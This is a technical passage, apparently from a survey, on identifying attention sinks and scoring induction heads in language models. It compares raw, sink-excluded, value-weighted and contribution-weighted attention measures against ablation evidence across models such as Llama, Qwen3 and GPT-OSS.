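*Contribution Weights* treats a token as a sink if its cosine similarity to BOS exceeds 0.95. The paper uses this rule to protect sinks when it tests which tokens a model can do without. The rule could also help in scoring heads, because it doesn't depend on how much attention a token receives. The score would still count an ordinary token that many queries attend to, but would exclude a second sink wherever it occurs.

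In a test on Qwen3 8B, predictions got worse early on when the researchers allowed sinks to be removed, even though they were removing the tokens that seemed least important. They attribute this to secondary sinks that scored as marginal on most measures. A rule based on total attention might miss such sinks too.

The similarity rule assumes that BOS is a sink, so it would not work in a model that has not learned to use BOS as one. It also relies on a single cutoff and excludes the same tokens for every head, although one head may get useful information from a token that another uses only as a sink.

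The survey by Su and colleagues describes a rule under which a token is a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds $\tau$ times the average, with 1,000 as an example of $\tau$. Every query gives out a total of 1, so the average token receives exactly 1. With $\tau$ at 1,000, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can therefore never have a sink, and a sink in a passage of 2,048 tokens would need 49 per cent of all the attention. The 5 per cent limit corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 102 in the same passage and about 5 in a text of 101 tokens, so a fixed multiple of the average is a poor way to compare texts of different lengths.

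Another method is to check whether a head concentrates its attention on a few positions without specifying them in advance. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) calculates the average weight $c_j$ that each of the $T$ positions receives and then measures how uneven these averages are:

$$C = 1 + \frac{1}{\log T}\sum_j c_j \log c_j$$

$C$ is 1 if one position receives all the attention and 0 if all positions receive the same amount. A head with a high $C$ but little weight on BOS probably has its sink elsewhere, and the paper found one such head in Pythia 410M. Unlike each query's entropy, $C$ distinguishes a head with a sink from a head that attends to a different single token for each query. But $C$ is also high when many queries attend to the same informative token.

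None of these rules is reliable enough to use alone. It is safer to look for sinks on separate text that does not contain the test's targets, and to check that candidates have short value vectors in the head being scored. The researcher can then fix the list of sinks before running the test, so that a target is not classed as a sink just because it receives a lot of attention.

### Models with learned sinks or gates

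The learned number in the softmax denominator of GPT-OSS, which OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes, lets part of a head's attention go to no position at all. If $m_{ij}$ is the match score between query $i$ and position $j$, and $b$ is the exponent of the learned term, the weights become

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{m_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{k \le i} e^{m_{ik}}}$$

*Heads of Security* (2026), a study of defences against malicious prompts, explains that the model discards the learned sink's share of attention without rescaling the other weights. The weights on actual tokens therefore sum to less than 1, so the "mul" denominator is no longer the number of queries.

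Suppose a Llama head gives BOS 0.6 of its attention, the target 0.3 and other tokens 0.1. A GPT-OSS head gives the same shares to the target and other tokens, but the remaining 0.6 goes to its learned sink. If BOS has a value vector close to zero and the heads are otherwise alike, their outputs are nearly the same. Averaging the target weights gives 0.3 for both. But applying "mul" to the visible weights without excluding BOS gives 0.3 for the Llama head and $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$ for the GPT-OSS head. The GPT-OSS head appears much better at induction only because the denominator already leaves out its sink.

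Excluding BOS from the Llama head would make the two scores equal, but GPT-OSS can have a sink on BOS in addition to its learned sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* found sinks on BOS in GPT-OSS's middle layers. The paper suggests that the model uses BOS to add a constant to its outputs, which the learned sink cannot do because it has no value vector. A fair comparison therefore needs the learned sink's share, the weight on BOS, and the target's share of the remaining weight. Researchers should also check what the weights sum to, because software could store them rescaled or keep the learned sink as an extra column.

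GPT-OSS can also distort the comparison because, according to OpenAI, every other layer attends only to a window of 128 tokens. Late in a long text, heads in these layers can attend to neither BOS nor an induction target more than 128 tokens back. If a test repeats a sequence of 1,000 tokens, these heads will score close to zero however well they match within their window. Repeating a sequence of 50 tokens instead keeps the target within the window.

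A gate applied after softmax causes the opposite error. The weights still sum to 1, but the gate can shrink the head's output. If a head gives the target 0.9 of its attention and the gate multiplies the output by 0.02, the target's effective weight is 0.018. A low sink mass therefore doesn't show that a head in a gated model is active. Multiplying the weights by the gate's value corrects this if the gate has one value per head and query. If the gate scales each entry of the output separately, no single factor can correct the weights, and the norm of the gated output is a better guide.

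Gates may also change what the remaining sinks do. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found that gating removed the sinks that acted as no-ops but increased the number that passed shared content to many positions. If language models behave the same way, excluding a gated model's remaining sinks is more likely to discard information that the head uses.

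## Weighting attention by value vectors: concept induction heads and contribution weights

Excluding sinks requires a list of them, and a list that suits one head may be wrong for another. Value-weighted attention needs no list. It multiplies each attention weight by the length of the attended token's value vector, so a sink with a short vector counts for little wherever it stands. Kobayashi and colleagues developed the idea in their work on BERT. Feucht and colleagues apply it to induction in four newer models, and rescale the products so that each query's shares sum to 1 again:

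$$A_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

Suppose a head gives the start token a weight of 0.7, the target 0.2 and another token 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1, 1 and 1. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding length gives 0.07, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.37. Dividing by this total gives shares of 0.19, 0.54 and 0.27, so the target now has the largest share instead of the start token.

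### Between the raw and the sink-excluded score

If the sink's value vector is $r$ times as long as the others, and the others all have the same length, the target's value-weighted share is

$$A_{\text{target}} = \frac{(1-s)\,p}{(1-s) + s\,r}$$

When $r$ is 1, this is the raw weight, $(1-s)p$. When $r$ is 0, it is $p$, the sink-excluded score. Value weighting therefore partially excludes the sink, to a degree determined by the model's own value vectors. Heads X and Y from the earlier example had raw scores of 0.36 and 0.38, although X found its target far more reliably. With $r$ at 0.1, their value-weighted scores are 0.78 and 0.40.

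The correction is weaker for heads that put almost all their attention on the sink. With $r$ at 0.1, a sink that takes 91 per cent of the raw weight still has half of the value-weighted attention. The correction is also weaker in models whose sinks have longer value vectors. *One Token Is Enough* measured average value-vector lengths of 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for ordinary tokens in the diffusion language model LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream, another diffusion language model. At those ratios, a sink with a raw weight of 0.7 would have 42 per cent of the value-weighted attention in LLaDA and 49 per cent in Dream.

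Value weighting is sometimes safer than excluding sink tokens, because a token that is a sink in some heads can have a long value vector in others. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. In *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) found two sinks near the start of the text in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Both have value vectors close to zero in most heads from layer 3 onwards. But in some heads of the last layer, the second token gets less attention than other tokens and has a much longer value vector. Excluding it from every head would discard its contribution to the output of those heads.

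### Heads that copy the next token and heads that copy the word

Feucht and colleagues needed to know where heads attend when a model copies a word that spans several tokens. Llama 2 splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". A standard induction head about to copy this word attends to "window", the next token to be copied. Feucht and colleagues propose that other heads, which they call concept induction heads, attend to "ane", because the model tends to store the meaning of a whole word at its last token.

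Their test prompt contains random tokens, a word of two to five tokens, a newline and the same random tokens again, and stops where the word should follow. Let $q$ be the last position in the prompt and $c_m$ the last token of the word. For comparison, they replace the word with random tokens, the first of which is $r_1$. The two scores are

$$\text{next-token matching} = \text{average of } A[q, r_1], \qquad \text{last-token matching} = \text{average of } A[q, c_m]$$

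The next-token score is an induction score with value weighting, averaged only over queries that have something to copy. Value weighting also reduces the newline's influence if that token is a sink with a short value vector.

Feucht and colleagues ranked heads by their causal copying scores, then used the next-token and last-token scores to check where the top heads attend. In Llama 2 7B, the 16 strongest token copiers tended to have high next-token scores, and the 16 strongest concept copiers tended to have high last-token scores. But head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2), the third-strongest token copier, also attends to the ends of words, and some concept copiers have next-token scores of up to 0.20. Last-token scores are lower overall, perhaps because heads spread their attention over the whole word.

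Ablation gives stronger evidence that the two groups have different functions. In Llama 2 7B, ablating the top concept copiers made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Ablating the top token copiers had the opposite effect. The model could copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either group is enough for that. When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token copiers and asked the model to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Llama 3 8B, given a short Python loop to copy, rewrote it as a one-line expression that produces the same output.

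The concept heads also seem to represent meaning independently of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of these heads from a prompt that translates the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". On their project page, they also combine the OV maps of the top concept heads into one matrix. Applying this matrix to the last token of "cardinals" produces words about sport, the Catholic Church or birds, depending on the prompt.

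Single heads have small effects. The strongest concept copier in Llama 2 7B raises the probability of a word's second token by 0.0011, and the next strongest by about a tenth of that. The evidence for concept heads therefore comes mainly from the experiments with groups of heads. Those experiments don't test value weighting, because neither the causal scores nor the ablations use it.

### Choices that change the answer

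Researchers can measure a value vector's length before applying the output matrix, as $\lVert v_j \rVert$, or after, as $\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$. Feucht and colleagues refer only to the length of the value vectors, which suggests $\lVert v_j \rVert$, but they cite Kobayashi and colleagues, who used $\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$. The output matrix can stretch some directions more than others. If it made the start token's vector in the opening example four times as long and left the other two unchanged, the target's share would fall from 0.54 to 0.34, and the start token would again have the largest share, at 0.48.

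The length after the output matrix is the better choice for a head score because it describes what the head adds to the running vector. It can also differ between heads that share value vectors. In Llama 3 8B, for example, heads share value vectors in groups of four, so a token's value vector has the same length in all four heads until each applies its own output matrix.

A vector's length can also be defined in more than one way. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe add up the absolute values of the vector's entries instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares. They found that this worked better for deciding which tokens a model could drop from memory.

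Rescaling usually matters more than either of these choices, because it hides how little a dormant head writes. The table compares two heads on a query with a match. The BOS value vector has length 0.01, and all others have length 1.

| | Dormant head | Active head |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on BOS | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Weight on the target | 0.045 | 0.70 |
| Weight on other tokens | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| Value-weighted score, rescaled | 0.76 | 0.78 |
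| Sum of the weighted lengths before rescaling | 0.06 | 0.90 |

The rescaled scores are almost equal, although the active head writes about 16 times as much of the target's value vector. The sum of the weighted lengths shows the difference, because a head's output can never be longer than this sum. The dormant head's rescaled score is also sensitive to the length of BOS's value vector. If that length were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the score would fall from 0.76 to 0.31, while the active head's score would hardly change.

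*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) avoids this problem by not rescaling. It measures a head's contribution as the average length of its output vector before the output matrix is applied, and tests the head's causal effect separately by setting that output to zero. But unscaled values are hard to compare between layers. Researchers can keep both kinds of information by reporting the rescaled score, which shows where a head's output comes from, and the output length relative to the layer's average, which shows how much the head writes.

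### Counting direction as well as length

Value weighting gives two vectors full credit even if they cancel each other. *Contribution Weights*, by Cunningham and Cirone, proposes a measure that takes direction into account. It projects each token's term onto the head's output, which shows how much of the output the term supplies. With $\tilde v_j = W_O v_j$, the contribution of token $j$ to the output at position $i$ is

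$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (a_{ij}\tilde v_j)}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = a_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert} \times \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to that of the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The contribution takes its sign from the cosine, so a token whose value vector points against the output has a negative contribution. The contributions add up to 1 because the weighted value vectors add up to the output.

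The opening example shows how this differs from value weighting if we give its vectors directions. The target's vector is $(1, 0)$, the other word's is $(0, 1)$, and the start token's is $(-0.1, 0)$, which points in the opposite direction to the target's. The table also shows the same head at rest, with 95 per cent of its attention on the start token and the rest divided between the two words as before.

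| Start-token weight | Measure | Start token | Target | Other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Raw | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | Value-weighted | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 0.70 | Contribution | −0.34 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | Raw | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | Value-weighted | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | Contribution | 1.44 | −0.50 | 0.07 |

When the start token's attention weight is 0.70, its term cancels part of the target's term, which value weighting cannot show. At 0.95, the start token's term is longer than the target's, so the output points in the start token's direction and the target's contribution is negative. The target's contribution changes from 0.97 to −0.50, although its value vector and its share of the non-sink attention stay the same. This correctly describes the makeup of the output, but it would be a poor induction score for a head that often attends mostly to the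 start token.

Contributions within one head also become extreme when the head's terms nearly cancel. If two terms lie along the same line with values of 0.5 and −0.49, they sum to 0.01, so their contributions are 50 and −49.

A second version of the measure projects each term onto the combined output of all the heads in a layer. The contributions then add up to 1 across the whole layer instead of within each head, so a dormant head gets a total close to zero. For example, if a layer has two heads whose outputs are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 0.1, their totals are 0.99 and 0.01. This solves the rescaling problem, but a head's score now depends on the other heads' outputs.

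### Removing tokens to compare the measures

Cunningham and Cirone tested the layer-wide version by removing tokens. In each head, they scored every token by its average contribution to later positions, using absolute values so that a token that strongly opposes the output also counts as important. They then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured the change in perplexity. If the measure is good, perplexity should rise a lot when the top tokens are removed and very little when the bottom tokens are removed.

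The experiments compared contribution weights with raw attention, value-weighted attention, and value-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output. They used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek 7B on school mathematics problems and educational web pages. On the mathematics problems, contribution weights did best in every model at every removal rate. Raw attention did worst, value weighting improved on it, and also accounting for direction produced the largest gain. Contribution weights also let Llama 3.1 8B keep its accuracy on question-answering tasks at higher removal rates.

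Dividing by the output length brought only a small gain. This is expected, because the division scales all the tokens for a given query equally. It changes how much the query counts in the average, but not how the tokens rank for that query.

Cunningham and Cirone also calculated how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor explains in Llama 3.1 8B. For tokens other than the first, attention weight alone explains 45 per cent, attention times length 58 per cent, and attention times cosine 83 per cent. For the first token, attention explains only 8 per cent, and length times cosine explains about 73 per cent. Because the contribution weight is exactly the product of the three factors, these figures show what drives the measure rather than what matters to the model. The removal tests are better evidence of what matters to the model because they measure perplexity, which is not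 part of the formula.

However, Cunningham and Cirone protected sinks from removal in their main tests because they wanted to find the tokens that carry meaning. In a separate test without this protection, removing the tokens with the most raw attention made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the largest contribution weights caused a more gradual decline. They treat the collapse as a sign that raw attention wrongly ranks sinks as important. But the test rates a measure higher when removing its top tokens does more damage, so raw attention arguably did better in this version.

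The collapse is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sink is unimportant because its value vector is short. The intervention zeroed value vectors but did not directly change the attention weights, which each layer computed from its altered input, so the damage came from losing what the tokens contributed. The test supports using contribution weights to rank ordinary tokens, but it does not show that they rank sinks correctly. It also does not compare heads, so it does not show which measure would best identify induction heads.

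### The first token's share in three Llama models

*Contribution Weights* also reports the first token's average weight on web text under each measure.

| Model | Raw attention | Value-weighted | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3B | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Llama 8B | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

In the 8B model, the first token's contribution is a fifth of its raw attention weight. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the length of the value vector; accounting for direction lowers the contribution only from 0.16 to 0.14. The average contribution is positive even though the first token's value vector tends to point against those of other tokens. This can happen when a head attends almost only to the first token, like the resting head in the earlier example, because that token's value vector then supplies most of the output and so points in the same direction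 as the output.

The table's 3B and 8B rows are identical, which is the possible copying error mentioned earlier. In the 1B model, the contribution figure is higher than the value-weighted figure, although according to the paper's summary, contribution weights reduce the first token's share further in all the models. If one of the identical rows is an error, the table has only one reliable case that supports the summary and one that contradicts it.

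The 1B result could be genuine, because the columns average over heads differently. The first two columns weight every head equally, while the contribution column gives more weight to heads that supply more of the layer's output. A few heads with long first-token vectors could therefore raise the contribution without changing the value-weighted average much. The paper also does not state whether it rescaled the value-weighted figures to sum to 1. If it did not, they are not shares, and they depend on the typical length of each model's value vectors.

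### A measure of size does not show an effect

A head can write a long vector that has no effect on the answer, because later layers may not use it or may cancel it. A head can also have the opposite effect from the one its attention pattern suggests. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that two of the ten heads with the highest induction scores in an ordinary small model lowered the probability of the correct token. In a model whose training rewarded copying less, six of the top ten did. Value weighting cannot reveal this because it uses the vector's length, which is never negative. Contribution weights do have a sign, but it shows only whether a token agrees with the output, which may itself favour a wrong answer.

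A token with a short value vector can still affect the output by drawing attention away from other tokens, which the vector's length does not measure. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe used value-weighted attention to choose which half of a model's stored tokens to delete, and it beat two methods based on attention alone on at least 12 of 16 long-text tasks in each of two models. But they had to protect the first few tokens from deletion. Those tokens get low scores because their value vectors are so short, yet deleting them would change the attention weights on the remaining tokens. In the opening example, deleting the start token would raise the other two weights from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.67 and 0.33, making their part of the output more than three times as long.

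Ablation results can also reflect a head's resting behaviour. To find the heads behind newly learned abilities, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gave a head in an earlier version of a model its attention pattern from a later version. Many of the heads that most changed the probability of the correct token had become sinks. The model may have improved because these heads stopped writing irrelevant content. The paper discards heads whose attention to the first token increased for every query, which focuses the search on heads that learned to attend elsewhere but leaves out any benefit from learning to attend to the first token.

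### No direct comparison against ablation

No published study seems to have compared raw, sink-excluded and value-weighted induction scores by ablating the heads each selects. Recent studies still choose heads by the raw score. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* ablates heads in order of their raw scores and compares them with random heads outside the top 300. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* draws its random heads from the same layers as the selected ones, which is a better control because heads in some layers matter more than others. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* compares a score with ablation results, but the score measures attention to BOS rather than induction. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* also compares a sink score with ablation results, and finds that removing heads with similar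 scores can improve or worsen performance.

A direct test could score every head in all three ways on the same matched queries, then ablate the same number of heads from each ranking. Heads that the scores rank differently, such as X and Y, would be the most informative, since the strongest induction heads score highly on every version.

The closest existing experiment concerns heads that retrieve a fact from a long text. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used questions whose answers require understanding the fact instead of copying a matching phrase. Their score measures how much each attended position directly raises the logit of the correct answer $y$:

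$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot (a_j\, W_O v_j)$$

Here $u_y$ is the direction that the model's final layer associates with $y$. They add up $\phi_j$ over the tokens of the fact and subtract the average contribution of a stretch of equal length elsewhere in the text. As a control, they replace $\phi_j$ with the attention weight $a_j$. If the fact takes up $n$ of $N$ tokens and receives a total weight $m$, the control score is

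$$m - \frac{n}{N-n}(1-m) = \frac{Nm - n}{N-n}$$

For a given text, this depends only on $m$, so the subtraction does not correct for sinks, and the control is in effect a raw attention score.

Gema and colleagues then ablated the top heads from each ranking and measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3 8B, ablating 50 heads lowered the result from 0.401 to 0.000 with their score and to 0.148 with the attention score. In Qwen3 32B, the result after ablation was 0.077 with their score and 0.346 with the attention score. Their score also lowered the result more in Gemma 3 12B, but the two scores had similar effects in Qwen3 14B and OLMo 3.1 32B. In Gemma 3 27B, the attention score lowered the result more. Ablating its top 20 heads left a result of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for their score.

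Measuring what a head writes therefore often helps, but not always. The experiment also cannot show whether correcting for sinks would have been enough, because the better score uses both the value vectors and the direction of the correct answer. A value-weighted version of the control would separate their effects.

The method selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them might lower that logit even if they retrieve nothing. To address this, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they interpret as heads that support the answer from other parts of the text, and performance hardly changed. But a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it attends to the fact, so this control only partly answers the objection.

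Even this score does not reliably identify which individual heads matter. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by patching instead, the two rankings shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3 8B and three in Gemma 3 12B. They therefore treat the selected heads as collectively important.
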